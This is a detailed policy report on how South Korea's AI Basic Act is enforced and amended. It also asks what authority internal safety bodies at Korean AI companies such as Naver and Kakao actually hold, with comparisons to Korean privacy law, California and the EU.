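Two developments make an extension more likely. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit to December 2027, as the lawyer 이광욱 noted in an August column for iNews24. MSIT's revised guidelines on high-impact AI may not appear until mid-2027. If MSIT resumed full enforcement in January, it would judge companies against guidance it was about to replace. It could avoid this by ending the grace period for notices and representatives first, since those duties are easier to understand.

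Even after an extension, MSIT could order a company that still had no risk management plan to make one.

So far, companies have mainly asked for help with labels and notices. The MSIT support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, and 212 of them (46 per cent) concerned transparency, according to the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper. The government's reading of the Act may be one reason. Officials thought in January that no model was covered, and they told The Korea Herald that no domestic service was yet high-impact AI. On that reading, no company was in breach of the main safety duties when the Act took effect, so there was no such breach to investigate.

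### What the maximum fine is worth

For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum Korean fine of 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of revenue. EU law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose AI. For the same company, that would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

Because the Korean maximum fine is a fixed sum, it takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. It would be 3 per cent of revenue for a startup with revenue of 1 billion won, but a startup of that size could not afford to train AI covered by Article 32. The developers most likely to come under the article are large companies, for which the fine would be a much smaller share of revenue.

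The fine is also small compared with the cost of safety measures. If a company expects a new model to bring in 100 million won a day, delaying it for two weeks to run more tests costs 1.4 billion won, or about 47 maximum fines. Hiring two risk specialists at 100 million won a year each costs 200 million won a year, or more than six maximum fines. A chief executive who considered only the fine would have no financial reason to do either.

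### Pressures stronger than the fine

A suspension would cost far more than a fine. If the model in the example were off the market for 30 days, the company would lose 3 billion won, or 100 times the maximum fine. Cooley writes that MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety, but this power may be narrower, because a corrective order has to stop or correct a breach of the Act. A developer might assess its model, take steps to reduce the risks, report the results and still release a dangerous model. MSIT could argue that the developer had not reduced the risks enough, but Article 32 does not define how much reduction is enough.

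A company that kept the service running despite a suspension order would risk the same fine of 30 million won, less than a third of what the service earns in a day. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a daily penalty for continued defiance. A Korean company would probably still obey, because MSIT also distributes much of the state's support for AI, and a company in an open dispute with the ministry could lose a grant or a contract.

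Public procurement is another incentive. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, and Shin & Kim reports that the ministry's proposed changes to the decree included a scheme to confirm which products qualify. A contract worth 500 million won equals almost 17 maximum fines. But 이광욱 points out that this confirmation is separate from the one for high-impact AI, so it is not proof that a company has met its safety duties. The existing preference for products with an impact assessment is more useful for internal safety work.

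Liability in court could eventually matter most, though it is weak today. 김 reported criticism in November that Korea lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident, and for compensating the victims. Liability is even weaker when each victim loses little, because few may sue. For example, a chatbot might expose the medical records of a million people, each of whom a court would award 100,000 won. The company would pay 1 billion won if only 1 per cent of them sued, but 100 billion won if all of them could sue together.

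A Class Action Act, still pending at the start of October, would make the second outcome possible. D&LLC's *Weekly Legislative Report* (2026) explains that the bill would extend class actions from securities cases to all claims for damages, including damage that occurred before the law took effect. If it passes in that form, a company could face a class action for harm its AI caused during the grace period. A written warning from its safety committee could then become important evidence, which gives managers a reason to take such warnings seriously.

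Privacy law is already in force, and Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, calls it the only Korean regulation with enough enforcement power for the job. OpenAI's record on domestic representatives supports him. The company acted before the privacy regulator's deadline but had still not completed its filing under the AI Basic Act by August. But privacy law is a poor substitute for Article 32 because it protects only personal data. It would cover a leak of medical records, but not a model that helped someone make a poison or shut down a power station.

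The harm that noncompliance does to a company's reputation is harder to measure. A corrective order against a well-known company would make the news and might drive customers away. But the public cannot see the results that developers submit under Article 32, so while MSIT issues no orders, people have little way to tell careless companies from careful ones.

### Does the Act have any force?

Min, a privacy lawyer, thinks the government deliberately made the Act ineffective by delaying the consequences of non-compliance and narrowing the Act's scope. He cites MSIT documents from September 2025 that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He also objects that the ministry set a very high compute threshold, added no new high-impact fields and let deployers rely on measures their developers had already taken.

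Some of this is overstated. Min expected a grace period of several years, but MSIT has so far committed to at least one year. Deployers of high-impact AI also remain responsible for human oversight and records, whatever the developer has done. His criticism of the fine is stronger, because the Act sets the maximum, which will be just as low when the grace period ends.

Civil society groups also objected to the delay. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network adds that the Act bans no uses of AI, whereas the EU prohibits some, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ban would let a company's internal safety body reject at least some uses outright. Because the Korean Act treats even the most troubling uses as risks to be managed, the body has to argue against each one individually.

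MSIT defends the Act as a starting point. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters in January that parliament had passed the law because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because the law was perfect. He said it was meant to let people use AI with trust rather than to stop its development. Frederico Costa, who heads AI and data policy in the region for the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), praised this approach in October. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) quotes him as saying that a first year of guidance before enforcement was the right order. Costa also cited research which found that European companies cut planned AI investment by about 20 per cent when they were unsure of the rules. AWS has an obvious interest in light regulation, but his point about the order is fair, since MSIT published its guidelines only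 as the Act took effect.

The ministry's case is much stronger for startups than for developers of covered AI. A 60-person company that is unsure whether its hiring software is high-impact needs advice more than a fine. A developer that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also afford lawyers and risk assessors. Parliament could cap fines for breaches of Article 32 at a percentage of revenue, which would affect very few companies, and keep the current maximum for everyone else.

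### The proposals to change the duties

The working group that MSIT set up in March 2026 is reviewing the whole Act. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* describes the group as a formal forum for industry, academia and civil society. The group does not appear to have published final proposals by December. Its decision on whether to keep the compute threshold could change who has to comply with Article 32.

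Members of parliament have moved faster. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. By 7 August, seven had gone to the National Assembly's science and technology committee and two were open for public comment. There is no sign that any of the bills described below had passed by December.

Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party introduced the most far-reaching proposal on 3 August. It would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could close a gap in Article 32, which does not cover dangerous models trained below its compute threshold. A company also could no longer settle whether its model is covered by deciding for itself that the model poses no broad and serious risk. But the state would need evidence before it could designate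 a model, and by then the model might already be in use.

On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party introduced a bill on AI agents. It would require operators to define in advance what an agent is allowed to do, and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when it connects to outside systems. For example, a company might let a hospital agent read prescriptions but not change doses. Someone would have to approve that limit before launch and any later change to it. Of all the bills, this one comes closest to requiring the kind of decision that a safety committee could make, although the company could still leave it to the product team.

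Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, proposed similar controls for public bodies on 21 July, including a security review before they use AI. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants high-impact AI to include systems that strongly influence job placement, work allocation and personnel management. Her bill would bring more software companies under Article 34, but it might not apply to the employers that use the software, because MSIT treats them as users.

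Business groups are pushing the other way. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes to the Act. According to Busan Ilbo, the federation complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers. MSIT's guideline already exempts such use, but it isn't binding, so the federation has reason to want the exemption in the law itself.

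The legislative framework that the presidential council adopted on 6 November is the only one of these initiatives already in effect. It guides ministries when they draft AI laws and places no duties on companies. It favours amending existing laws over passing new ones. It also calls for separate laws on defence and national security, rules that companies can predict, and an immediate response when AI causes harm. OhmyNews reports that this response requires a confirmed danger to life, physical safety or basic rights and a clear gap in the existing rules.

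Of the 274 bills the council sorted by subject, 157 were about developing AI or spreading its use, 102 were about misuse, and only 15 were about safety and trust. New safety duties are therefore unlikely to come from the number of bills alone. They are more likely to follow a serious accident, when the government could act quickly and companies would have little time to adjust. Kim Sung-won's bill is also hard to place in the framework, because public safety belongs in the Act but national security may belong in a separate law.

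At an MSIT strategy meeting on 25 November, the law professor Yoon Hye-sun proposed compulsory insurance for AI providers and graded licences for individual researchers, according to OhmyNews. The ministry has not adopted either proposal. An insurer that had to pay for accidents might charge a company more if nobody there had the power to stop a faulty product.

### Whether to wait or build now

A company could reasonably wait before setting up compliance procedures, because the working group may change the tests for covered AI and MSIT is rewriting its guidelines. A procedure designed around the draft safety notice might need replacing within a year. Foreign companies have been slow to submit their filings on domestic representatives, which suggests that some already think this way.

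Suppose a company would save 100 million won in salaries and rework by waiting a year to set up a safety team, and that a working team would halve the chance of an accident costing 10 billion won. If that chance is 3 per cent a year, the team saves 150 million won on average, and the company should set it up now. If the chance is 1 per cent, the team saves only 50 million won, and waiting is cheaper. Waiting would still be cheaper in the second case even if the company were sure to be fined 30 million won. The company's decision depends on how dangerous its product is and how much of the damage it would have to pay for, and hardly at all on the Act's penalties.

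Some work will be useful whatever the rules become. 이광욱 advises companies to list all the AI they use before they set up an ethics committee, including tools that staff have adopted without permission. The list should record who supplies each system, what data goes into it, how it affects decisions and where a person reviews the result. A company needs this information under the present Act, and would need it under Kim Hyun's bill to decide what its agents may do. The list also shows which products someone should have the power to stop, though it doesn't give anyone that power. Adding that person's name to each entry would take little effort and would still be useful under any amendment now before parliament.

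## What power an internal safety body can be given under the Act

The Act names only one kind of internal safety body, the private autonomous AI ethics committee. Under Article 28, an AI business operator, or a university or institute that does AI research, may set one up but does not have to. CSET describes the law as encouraging these committees, but the encouragement is mild, and MSIT cannot fine a company for not having one.

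### What an Article 28 committee can do

The committee's main task is to check whether the organisation follows the national AI ethics principles when it researches, develops and uses AI. It can also look into safety problems and human rights violations, investigate and supervise the organisation's AI projects and their results, train staff in the principles, and write ethical guidelines for particular fields.

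Although Article 28 uses the word "supervise", it does not give the committee a right to see test results, question engineers or stop a project, and it does not protect members from dismissal. The company settles all of this in the committee's own rules, which could give the committee a veto over every launch or limit it to organising a yearly lecture.

The company also chooses the members, within three limits. They cannot all be of the same sex. The committee must include someone with the experience and knowledge to judge whether AI is socially and ethically acceptable, and someone who does not work for the organisation. A nine-member committee of seven product managers, a staff ethicist and one outsider would comply, as long as it had both men and women. If it decided by majority, the product managers could win every vote. The minister may publish model guidelines on fair and neutral membership,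 but these would also be advisory.

*헬스케어 생성형 인공지능 연구에 대한 기관생명윤리위원회의 역할과 생명윤리법 개정 방향* (2025), Kim Jun-hyuk's paper on the ethical review of medical AI, illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case. A medical centre trains a model to predict heart disease from its hospitals' records. A data review board confirms that the centre has removed or replaced the details that identify patients, and the centre proceeds without further review. During internal testing, a researcher finds that the model gives worse results for patients with disabilities and rare diseases, because many such patients are missing from the hospitals' data. Management does not want to waste the money already spent, so it suppresses the finding and launches the model.

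An Article 28 committee could have investigated the finding, but only if someone had reported it. Even then, management could have ignored the committee's advice. To change the outcome, the centre's own rules would have had to require researchers to report such findings to the committee and require the committee's consent for the launch.

### What the ethics principles of August 2026 add

The government did not issue the ethics principles that Article 27 provides for until seven months after the Act took effect. In the meantime, committees could use the older national standards, which consist of three core principles and ten requirements, according to Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*. MSIT presented a draft of the new principles at a seminar on 14 August 2026, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles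 Released* (2026). The final text, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), is dated 21 August and sets out three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency.

The most useful passage for a safety committee is in the notes on accountability. It says AI suppliers should make clear each person's role, responsibility and decision-making authority in developing, providing and operating AI, and keep a record of important decisions and changes. Other notes say suppliers should provide a way to restrict or stop an AI, limit what it can access, and check during development whether people could misuse it to cause large-scale harm.

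A committee could cite the accountability passage when it asks management who has the power to stop a launch. But the text does not call for this authority to be independent, so the company would still be following it if management named the head of product.

The principles apply to more organisations than the Act's duties do. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) emphasises that they also hold users responsible, and the text counts any organisation that uses AI in its work as a user. A bank that buys loan-screening software has no duties under the Act if MSIT's reading is right, but under the principles it should still check the software's results and step in when necessary. Its risk committee could use the principles as a checklist.

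The text describes itself as a voluntary norm without legal force, and the notes are not to be read as adding duties. It also does not rank the principles when they conflict. If a committee wanted to delay a medical model for safety reasons, the product team could reply that fairness means giving patients access sooner. The text would leave them to find a balance, so the result would depend on who has the final say in the company.

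Critics focused on the lack of sanctions. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre on AI and data policy at Gachon University, said the principles declare what the government considers important and impose no obligation (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). He thinks their effect will depend on more concrete codes in each industry. In the same article, an industry official said developers obviously have to do these things anyway, so the principles would have little practical impact.

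The official is probably right about general aims such as safety, but it is less clear that developers already write down who may stop a launch. The government plans to publish self-assessment checklists for companies. Including a question about who may stop a launch would make it much harder for companies to satisfy the accountability passage with a vague answer.

### How Korean law creates authority elsewhere

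Other Korean laws set an internal officer's powers instead of leaving them to the company. The Personal Information Protection Act requires organisations that process personal data to have a chief privacy officer, although in the smallest businesses the owner can take the role. The officer can inspect how the company handles data and demand reports from staff, and must act at once on learning of a breach of privacy law. The company has to let the officer work independently and must not, without good reason, penalise them for doing the job. The decree under that law also requires the company to give the officer access to information about data processing, adequate staff and resources, and a way to report directly to the chief executive or the board.

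Amendments passed in early 2026 strengthen the officer's position at larger companies, where the board must now approve the officer's appointment and dismissal and receives the officer's reports. The amendments also make the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting personal data and raise the maximum fine for the most serious or repeated breaches to 10 per cent of revenue. A company with revenue of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 100 billion won, more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

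Even this officer has no general veto over new products. The officer has a legal basis for objecting to a planned chatbot that would use medical records unlawfully, and can raise the objection directly with the directors. But privacy law gives the officer no say over a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data.

The chief information security officer has a weaker position. As of 2025, the law on information networks required online and telecommunications companies above a certain size to appoint one and notify MSIT. At the largest companies, the officer could not hold unrelated posts, so the head of IT could not also be in charge of checking its security. This restriction protects the officer's time and reduces conflicts of interest, but it does not give the officer the right to shut down an insecure service, or a fixed term during which management cannot dismiss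 them.

Only the institutional review board, under the Bioethics and Safety Act, has a clear power to block anything. Hospitals, universities and other institutions that do research on people must have one, and researchers must submit their plans to it before they begin. According to Kim Jun-hyuk, the board reviews whether the research is ethically and scientifically sound, whether participants have properly consented, and how the researchers will protect participants' safety and personal data. It also supervises the research once it begins. Members cannot review projects they are involved in, and the institution must support the board so that it stays independent.

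The membership rules in Article 28 closely resemble those for review boards, which must also include an outsider, someone able to judge social and ethical questions, and members of both sexes. But a review board gets its power from the rule that work cannot start until the board has reviewed it, and Article 28 has no such rule.

Kim Jun-hyuk proposes that in health care the review board also serve as the Article 28 committee, because their work overlaps and a second committee would look like excessive regulation. The board would check how developers plan to deal with invented answers, whether their data represent all patient groups, whether clinicians can intervene in important decisions, and whether an independent party will test the model. It would also check that developers plan to publish safety reports once the model is in use.

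This would give some AI developers a body that can refuse approval, but only where their work counts as research on people. Kim Jun-hyuk concedes that extending the board's present task of protecting participants to all of these matters could go too far, so he calls for an amendment to the bioethics law. Review boards would also need members who understand AI, because a board of doctors and lawyers might miss a flaw in how a developer tested its model.

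He also proposes that the board carry out the safety checks mentioned in Article 30 of the AI Basic Act. He describes these checks as compulsory for high-impact AI, although Article 30 only requires operators to make an effort to obtain them. Operators also have a commercial reason to obtain them, since Shin & Kim notes that public bodies are to give priority to high-impact products that have passed.

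### What California and the EU expect inside a company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does not require a safety committee either, but it does require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. If a developer's framework promised that a safety officer would approve each release, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing a model without that approval.

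California's law protects employees who report serious dangers if their job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell their directors about the reports at least every three months. A safety officer at a large developer can therefore reach the board even if the chief executive wants to keep the matter quiet. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require developers to provide such a channel.

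The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers company organisation in the most detail. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. They also agree to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code lets each company decide who makes that judgement, so a well-funded safety team could still be overruled on a release.

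| Body or rules | Can it block a release? | To whom does it report? | Protection from management | Information and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee (AI Basic Act, Article 28) | Only if the company allows it | The company decides | None in the Act | The company decides |
| Overseer of high-impact AI (AI Basic Act, Article 34) | No; the guideline recommends clear authority to intervene in a running system | The company decides, but must publish its risk organisation | None in the Act | Records of safety measures, kept for five years |
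| Chief privacy officer | No general veto; must act on breaches of privacy law | Chief executive or board | No penalties without good reason; at larger companies, the board approves dismissal | Access to information on data processing; adequate resources |
| Chief information security officer (2025 rules) | No | Largely for the company to decide | No unrelated posts at the largest companies | Largely for the company to decide |
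| Institutional review board | Yes, for research on people | Head of the institution | Duty on the institution to support its independence | Research plans; administrative and financial support |
| California's frontier AI law | No required body; the company must review risks when it decides on release | Directors receive staff reports at least quarterly | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | No specific requirement |
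| EU code of practice (voluntary) | No required veto; the company proceeds only if it accepts the risk | Oversight at senior level | No retaliation against staff who report risks to the authorities | Staff, money, information and computing power |

The review board has the strongest power to block, and the privacy officer has the best access to the board of directors, so a company that wanted a strong AI safety body could not just copy one of them.

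### Choosing a design

A Korean company has wide freedom to design its own safety body. Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains that Korean law does not generally require an AI committee. Management usually runs a company's AI work, and the board oversees that work where it creates a material risk. In financial companies, existing committees on risk, internal control or audit may have more specific roles.

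Suppose a company with 400 employees has promised to deliver a new loan-screening service to banks on 1 June 2027 and will owe them 20 million won for each day it is late. Tests completed on 20 May show that the service wrongly rejects 9 per cent of creditworthy applicants over 60, compared with 6 per cent of younger ones. Engineers need until 22 June to correct this, so fixing it before launch would cause a 21-day delay and cost the company 420 million won in penalties.

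An advisory committee could include a consumer advocate and a statistician without making them responsible for running the business. Such a committee is cheap, and staff may speak more openly to people who do not control their pay. It could help the company identify risks under Article 34 and assess effects on basic rights under Article 35. If the company makes AI covered by Article 32, the committee could also question its risk assessment under that article. But in this example the committee could only recommend a delay, and a chief executive facing 420 million won in penalties might reject the recommendation and launch on time.

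If a company requires a risk officer's signature before launch, the officer could block the launch by refusing to sign. One person can also act faster than a committee, which matters when a running service goes wrong or MSIT needs a report quickly. The same officer could keep the Article 34 records and, for covered AI, supervise the Article 32 results, so that one person sees both the evidence and the decision.

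Management can easily pressure a single officer, especially one who reports to the head of product. A chief executive could also replace the officer on 25 May with someone who will sign. The company could make this harder by adopting the privacy law's solution, a direct reporting line to the board and a rule that only the board can dismiss the officer.

A board committee with a veto would have more authority, because the chief executive answers to the board. It suits decisions that could threaten the whole company, such as the release of a covered model. But directors often know little about AI, and if they rely on management's summary, they may approve the loan service without learning about the older applicants.

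The veto may also not be final, because Korea's Commercial Act lets the full board reconsider most decisions of its committees. A chief executive with enough support among the directors could therefore have it overturned. But the whole board would have to consider the reversal, so its members could not later claim they had not been told. Only directors can sit on a board committee, so the consumer advocate and the statistician would have to advise it from outside.

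None of the three designs works well if the company fixes the launch date before consulting the safety body. By 20 May, the contracts already set a penalty of 20 million won for each day of delay, so the three weeks the officer asked for would have cost the company 420 million won. The company could have avoided this by agreeing with the banks that it could postpone the launch for safety reasons without a penalty. The safety body should therefore have a say before the company announces a date.

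Records can also fail if staff write them after the decision. If staff write the risk assessment on 10 June to explain a launch on 1 June, they will almost certainly conclude that the launch was justified. Article 34's requirement to keep records for five years does not prevent this. A company could prevent it by setting up its release system so that engineers cannot put a model into service until the officer has entered a decision and the reasons for it. This would also stop engineers from bypassing the officer by mistake.

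For a company of this size, the best choice is probably an officer who can stop a launch, advised by outside experts, with management able to appeal to the board. The officer can act quickly, and management can still have a poor decision overturned, but it must explain itself to the directors. A company with 20 employees could hardly afford all this. It could instead let an engineer from another team stop a release, and require the chief executive to write down the reasons for overruling the engineer.

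### Do reporting duties create authority?

Safety staff may gain some power even if the company does not plan it. Whoever signs a report to MSIT needs to know whether it is true, and can therefore demand test results that the product team would rather not share. A deadline makes this demand harder to put off. If the 24-hour deadline in the draft notice on Article 32 became binding, a safety officer responsible for reporting could call an executive at night and expect an answer. After a few such incidents, product managers might start consulting the officer before a launch to avoid trouble later.

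This influence depends on timing. A developer can release a covered model before it submits its results to MSIT, so an officer who refuses to sign the results may delay the submission while the public is already using the model. The duties for high-impact AI give employees more leverage, because the self-assessment comes before launch and an employee asked to be the named overseer can refuse until the role's powers are put in writing.

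The Act could just as easily leave the safety team with no more say over launches than before. It places its duties on the company, which can have its lawyers write the reports. Lawyers know how to answer a regulator, and they have good reason to keep admissions out of them. The safety team would then supply technical paragraphs for a document it does not control. That would support ITIF's complaint about paperwork.

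Korea's experience with privacy and security officers gives more support to the sceptics. After hackers stole the data of more than 23 million SK Telecom customers, the privacy regulator fined the company about 135 billion won in August 2025. It found that the privacy officer's role covered only IT services, not the telephone network, where the theft took place. A government investigation led by MSIT found that the security officer also oversaw only the IT side, a little over half of the company's assets, although under the law the officer was supposed to oversee security across the whole company.

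SK Telecom had therefore appointed both officers, but their authority did not cover the systems that the hackers reached. A single company is weak evidence about Korean firms in general, especially as it was investigated because something had gone wrong, and a company whose privacy officer had stopped a dangerous project would not have attracted an investigation. The case does show that a large company can fill a post required by law without giving its holder authority over the most important risks.

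Medical research offers a second example, in which an ethics board has the power to block projects. Kim Jun-hyuk describes guidance from the privacy regulator under which a project that has passed a data review can obtain an exemption from ethical review within seven days. The guidance followed industry complaints in 2023 about having to go through both reviews. But the data review mainly checks whether researchers have hidden patients' identities, while the ethics board also considers whether the research is safe. The rule therefore let researchers avoid the ethics board by passing a narrower, easier check. Kim regards it as a mistake that confuses the two reviews.

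AI companies could treat a complete file of the Act's paperwork as proof that a model is safe to release. The 2026 amendments to the privacy law suggest that lawmakers no longer expected duties alone to give a privacy officer authority. The law already required companies to have a privacy officer who worked independently, but lawmakers still saw a need to give the board a say in the officer's appointment and removal.

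## What Korean companies have changed since the Act was passed

Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, and published a new safety framework in July. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) lists the Act as one of three reasons for the framework. But the board already had the final decision on AI safety in June 2024, six months before parliament passed the Act, according to Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024).

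Evidence on the other large companies is older. In October 2024, SPRi described safety or ethics bodies at LG AI Research, Kakao, KT and SK Telecom as well as Naver, so all five had such bodies before the Act passed. SPRi did not cover Samsung Electronics, and it drew its Korean examples mainly from sustainability and business reports, which companies write partly for investors.

In the table, "not checked" means that a company's documents from 2025 and 2026 may contain the answer, not that the company has kept it secret.

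| Company | Who judges AI safety, and can they block a release? | Duties under the Act now | Changes after December 2024, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | AI Safety Center manages the work; a board committee makes final decisions; no explicit veto for the centre | Transparency; high-impact duties for services in listed fields | New centre and framework in 2026; names the Act as one of three reasons for the framework |
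| Samsung Electronics | Not checked | Transparency for any generative AI services it offers | Not checked |
| LG AI Research | In 2024, an ethics committee and ethics office; SPRi describes no veto | Depends on the services it offers | Not checked |
| Kakao | In 2024, a group-wide technology ethics committee; SPRi describes no veto | Transparency for generative AI services; high-impact duties possible in lending | Published safety scores for two small models in 2026; reason not checked |
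| SK Telecom | In 2024, an AI governance unit; SPRi describes no veto | Transparency for generative AI services | Not checked |
| KT | In 2024, a Responsible AI Center; SPRi describes no veto | Transparency for generative AI services | Not checked |

Article 32 probably does not apply to any of the six for the models they developed themselves. In September, Segye Ilbo quoted Choi Byung-ho of Korea University as saying that no Korean model had yet passed one trillion parameters, while outsiders estimate that the largest American models have more than ten trillion.

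### What the other companies had in 2024

Kakao formed its committee in July 2022. The chief technology officers of Kakao's affiliates, including KakaoBank and KakaoPay, met monthly to review services for safety and compliance with the group's charter on algorithms. They understand the technology, but they are also responsible for building it. SPRi mentions no rule requiring the committee's approval before a launch, so an affiliate could perhaps launch a service between meetings.

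At LG AI Research, an ethics office checked projects for problems in advance. Teams ranked the problems by potential risk and by how hard they were to solve, and started with those that were both risky and difficult. In a project to make customer service more efficient at LG companies, researchers following this process removed abusive language from the training data and developed an automatic filter. SPRi does not describe a rule for what happens when a team cannot fix a serious problem and still wants to launch.

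KT set up its Responsible AI Center in April 2024 to write policy, build a system for managing levels of risk and work with institutions abroad. SK Telecom put its AI governance unit under the executive in charge of external relations, who does not run the products. This gives the unit some distance from the products, but it could easily end up explaining the company's decisions to outsiders rather than influencing them.

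SPRi's general conclusion is more favourable, that the heads of such bodies mostly rank with top executives and can stop or change the development and release of high-risk AI. This fits some of the foreign companies it studied, such as OpenAI, whose rules at the time allowed it to release only models with a risk score of "medium" or below. Among the Korean examples, only Naver's supports the claim. SPRi itself concluded that Korean companies were still mostly issuing ethics guidelines, while foreign ones had begun to take technical measures.

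### Naver's rules before and after the Act

Both of Naver's frameworks sort AI by how the company uses it and how serious the risk is, but they prescribe different next steps.

| Use and risk | June 2024 framework | July 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Special use, high risk | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special use, lower risk | Release to authorised users only | Set up suitable safety measures before launch |
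| General use, high risk | Withhold until the company has taken further safety measures | Set up suitable safety measures before launch |
| General use, lower risk | Release and monitor | For services with a narrow scope, set up safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |

Naver changed the meaning of "special" between 2024 and 2026, so the move from a ban to an assessment in the top row is not clearly a loss of authority. In 2024, its example of a special use was making biochemical weapons. In 2026, the special domain covers the fields of high-impact AI under the Act, such as health care and lending. A ban makes sense for a system that could help someone build a weapon, but would be excessive for one that helps a doctor read scans.

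The 2026 framework has no equivalent ban for the older danger. It groups risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the wider network of AI services) and by what they threaten (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). Biological weapons would fall under threats to life, but a team building a shopping assistant may not think to check for that risk. The 2026 framework also omits the 2024 framework's category for humans losing control of AI and its requirement to review the most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.

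Naver still publishes the 2024 document and now lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, so the old rules may still apply. If they do, Naver should say so. Otherwise, an employee who wanted to stop a launch might first have to win an argument about which framework was in force.

Naver's 2026 framework requires the service team to complete an impact assessment before launch. Naver also uses test results to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but the framework does not specify what happens if the service fails. Suppose tests showed that a health adviser sometimes recommended unsafe medicines to pregnant women. The AI Safety Center could object, and the board's risk management committee could stop the launch if someone brought the matter to it. In 2024, a risk management working group chose which issues to raise with the board. The new framework keeps the group but leaves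 out this rule, and it does not give the Center a right to go to the board itself.

The reporting line has also changed. SPRi described Naver's earlier safety body, the Future AI Center, as reporting directly to the chief executive. The new centre is part of the chief corporate responsibility officer's organisation. This separates it from the product teams but may put another manager between it and the chief executive. The framework includes a commitment that the centre "maintains its independence", but no rule on who can dismiss its head.

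The centre's access to information has probably improved most. Under a company-wide process called CHEC 2.0, it works with service teams from planning until after launch. The original CHEC, which began in 2022, was a consultation on ethics. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정) describes a progress report that Naver published in September 2026. The company had divided its risks into 110 items and built a toolkit that rates answers for harmfulness and usefulness. It had also used CHEC 2.0 to check AI Tab, a service launched in June, from design to release. The article does not mention any launch that the centre delayed or refused.

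### How much the Act explains

Naver's original rules match the voluntary pledges made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 more closely than they match the Act. At the summit, 16 companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits set in advance. Less than four weeks later, Naver published its framework, which includes the words "Do not deploy". Naver does not mention the summit in the framework, so the evidence for a connection is the framework's timing and content.

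Foreign developers probably influenced Naver's framework too. SPRi points out that its three-month reviews and sixfold trigger resemble the rules at Google and Anthropic. By early December 2024, before the Act passed, Naver was presenting the framework at the United Nations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*.

Of Naver's later changes, the new definition of the special domain has the clearest link to the Act, because it uses the Act's category of high-impact AI. The progress report also describes notices that tell users about AI in the shopping agent and a weather service. These notices fit the transparency duty that began in January 2026, and Naver's promise to make notices about realistic AI output easy to recognise is close to the duty's wording.

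The case is weaker for the AI Safety Center. The timing fits, but Naver does not explain why it founded the centre. The new risk categories seem to reflect the company's business more than the Act. Naver's other two reasons for the 2026 framework were that it was adding AI to more of its services and that one service now often combines several models. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) also links the framework to this strategy. Naver's 2024 rules were written for single models, so it would have had reason to revise them even without the Act.

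Kakao may have published its safety scores more because of competition than because of the Act. *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) reports that the company tested models with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters for harmful and biased output. Kakao announced a combined score of 0.70 and compared the models favourably with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Such a comparison helps sell a model, and Article 32 does not require it for models this small. Readers also cannot tell from the scores who at Kakao could have stopped the release if the results had been poor.

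Other rules could lead financial companies to make the same changes. Chambers and Partners notes that these companies already manage biased data, faulty models and consumer harm through their internal controls. If KakaoBank gave a risk officer more power over a lending model, the Act would be only one possible reason.

Customers may become a stronger influence than either. Choi Jeong-ju, who heads AI research at the software company Konan Technology, told Segye Ilbo that if buyers of advanced models began to require independent verification, Korean companies would compete on their ability to verify AI, and those without that ability would have to buy test results from others. A supplier could then lose a contract over a bad test, so its safety staff would have a commercial argument for delay. Foreign buyers and EU law could have a similar effect, but Naver's 2026 framework refers only to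 "global developments" and names no foreign law.

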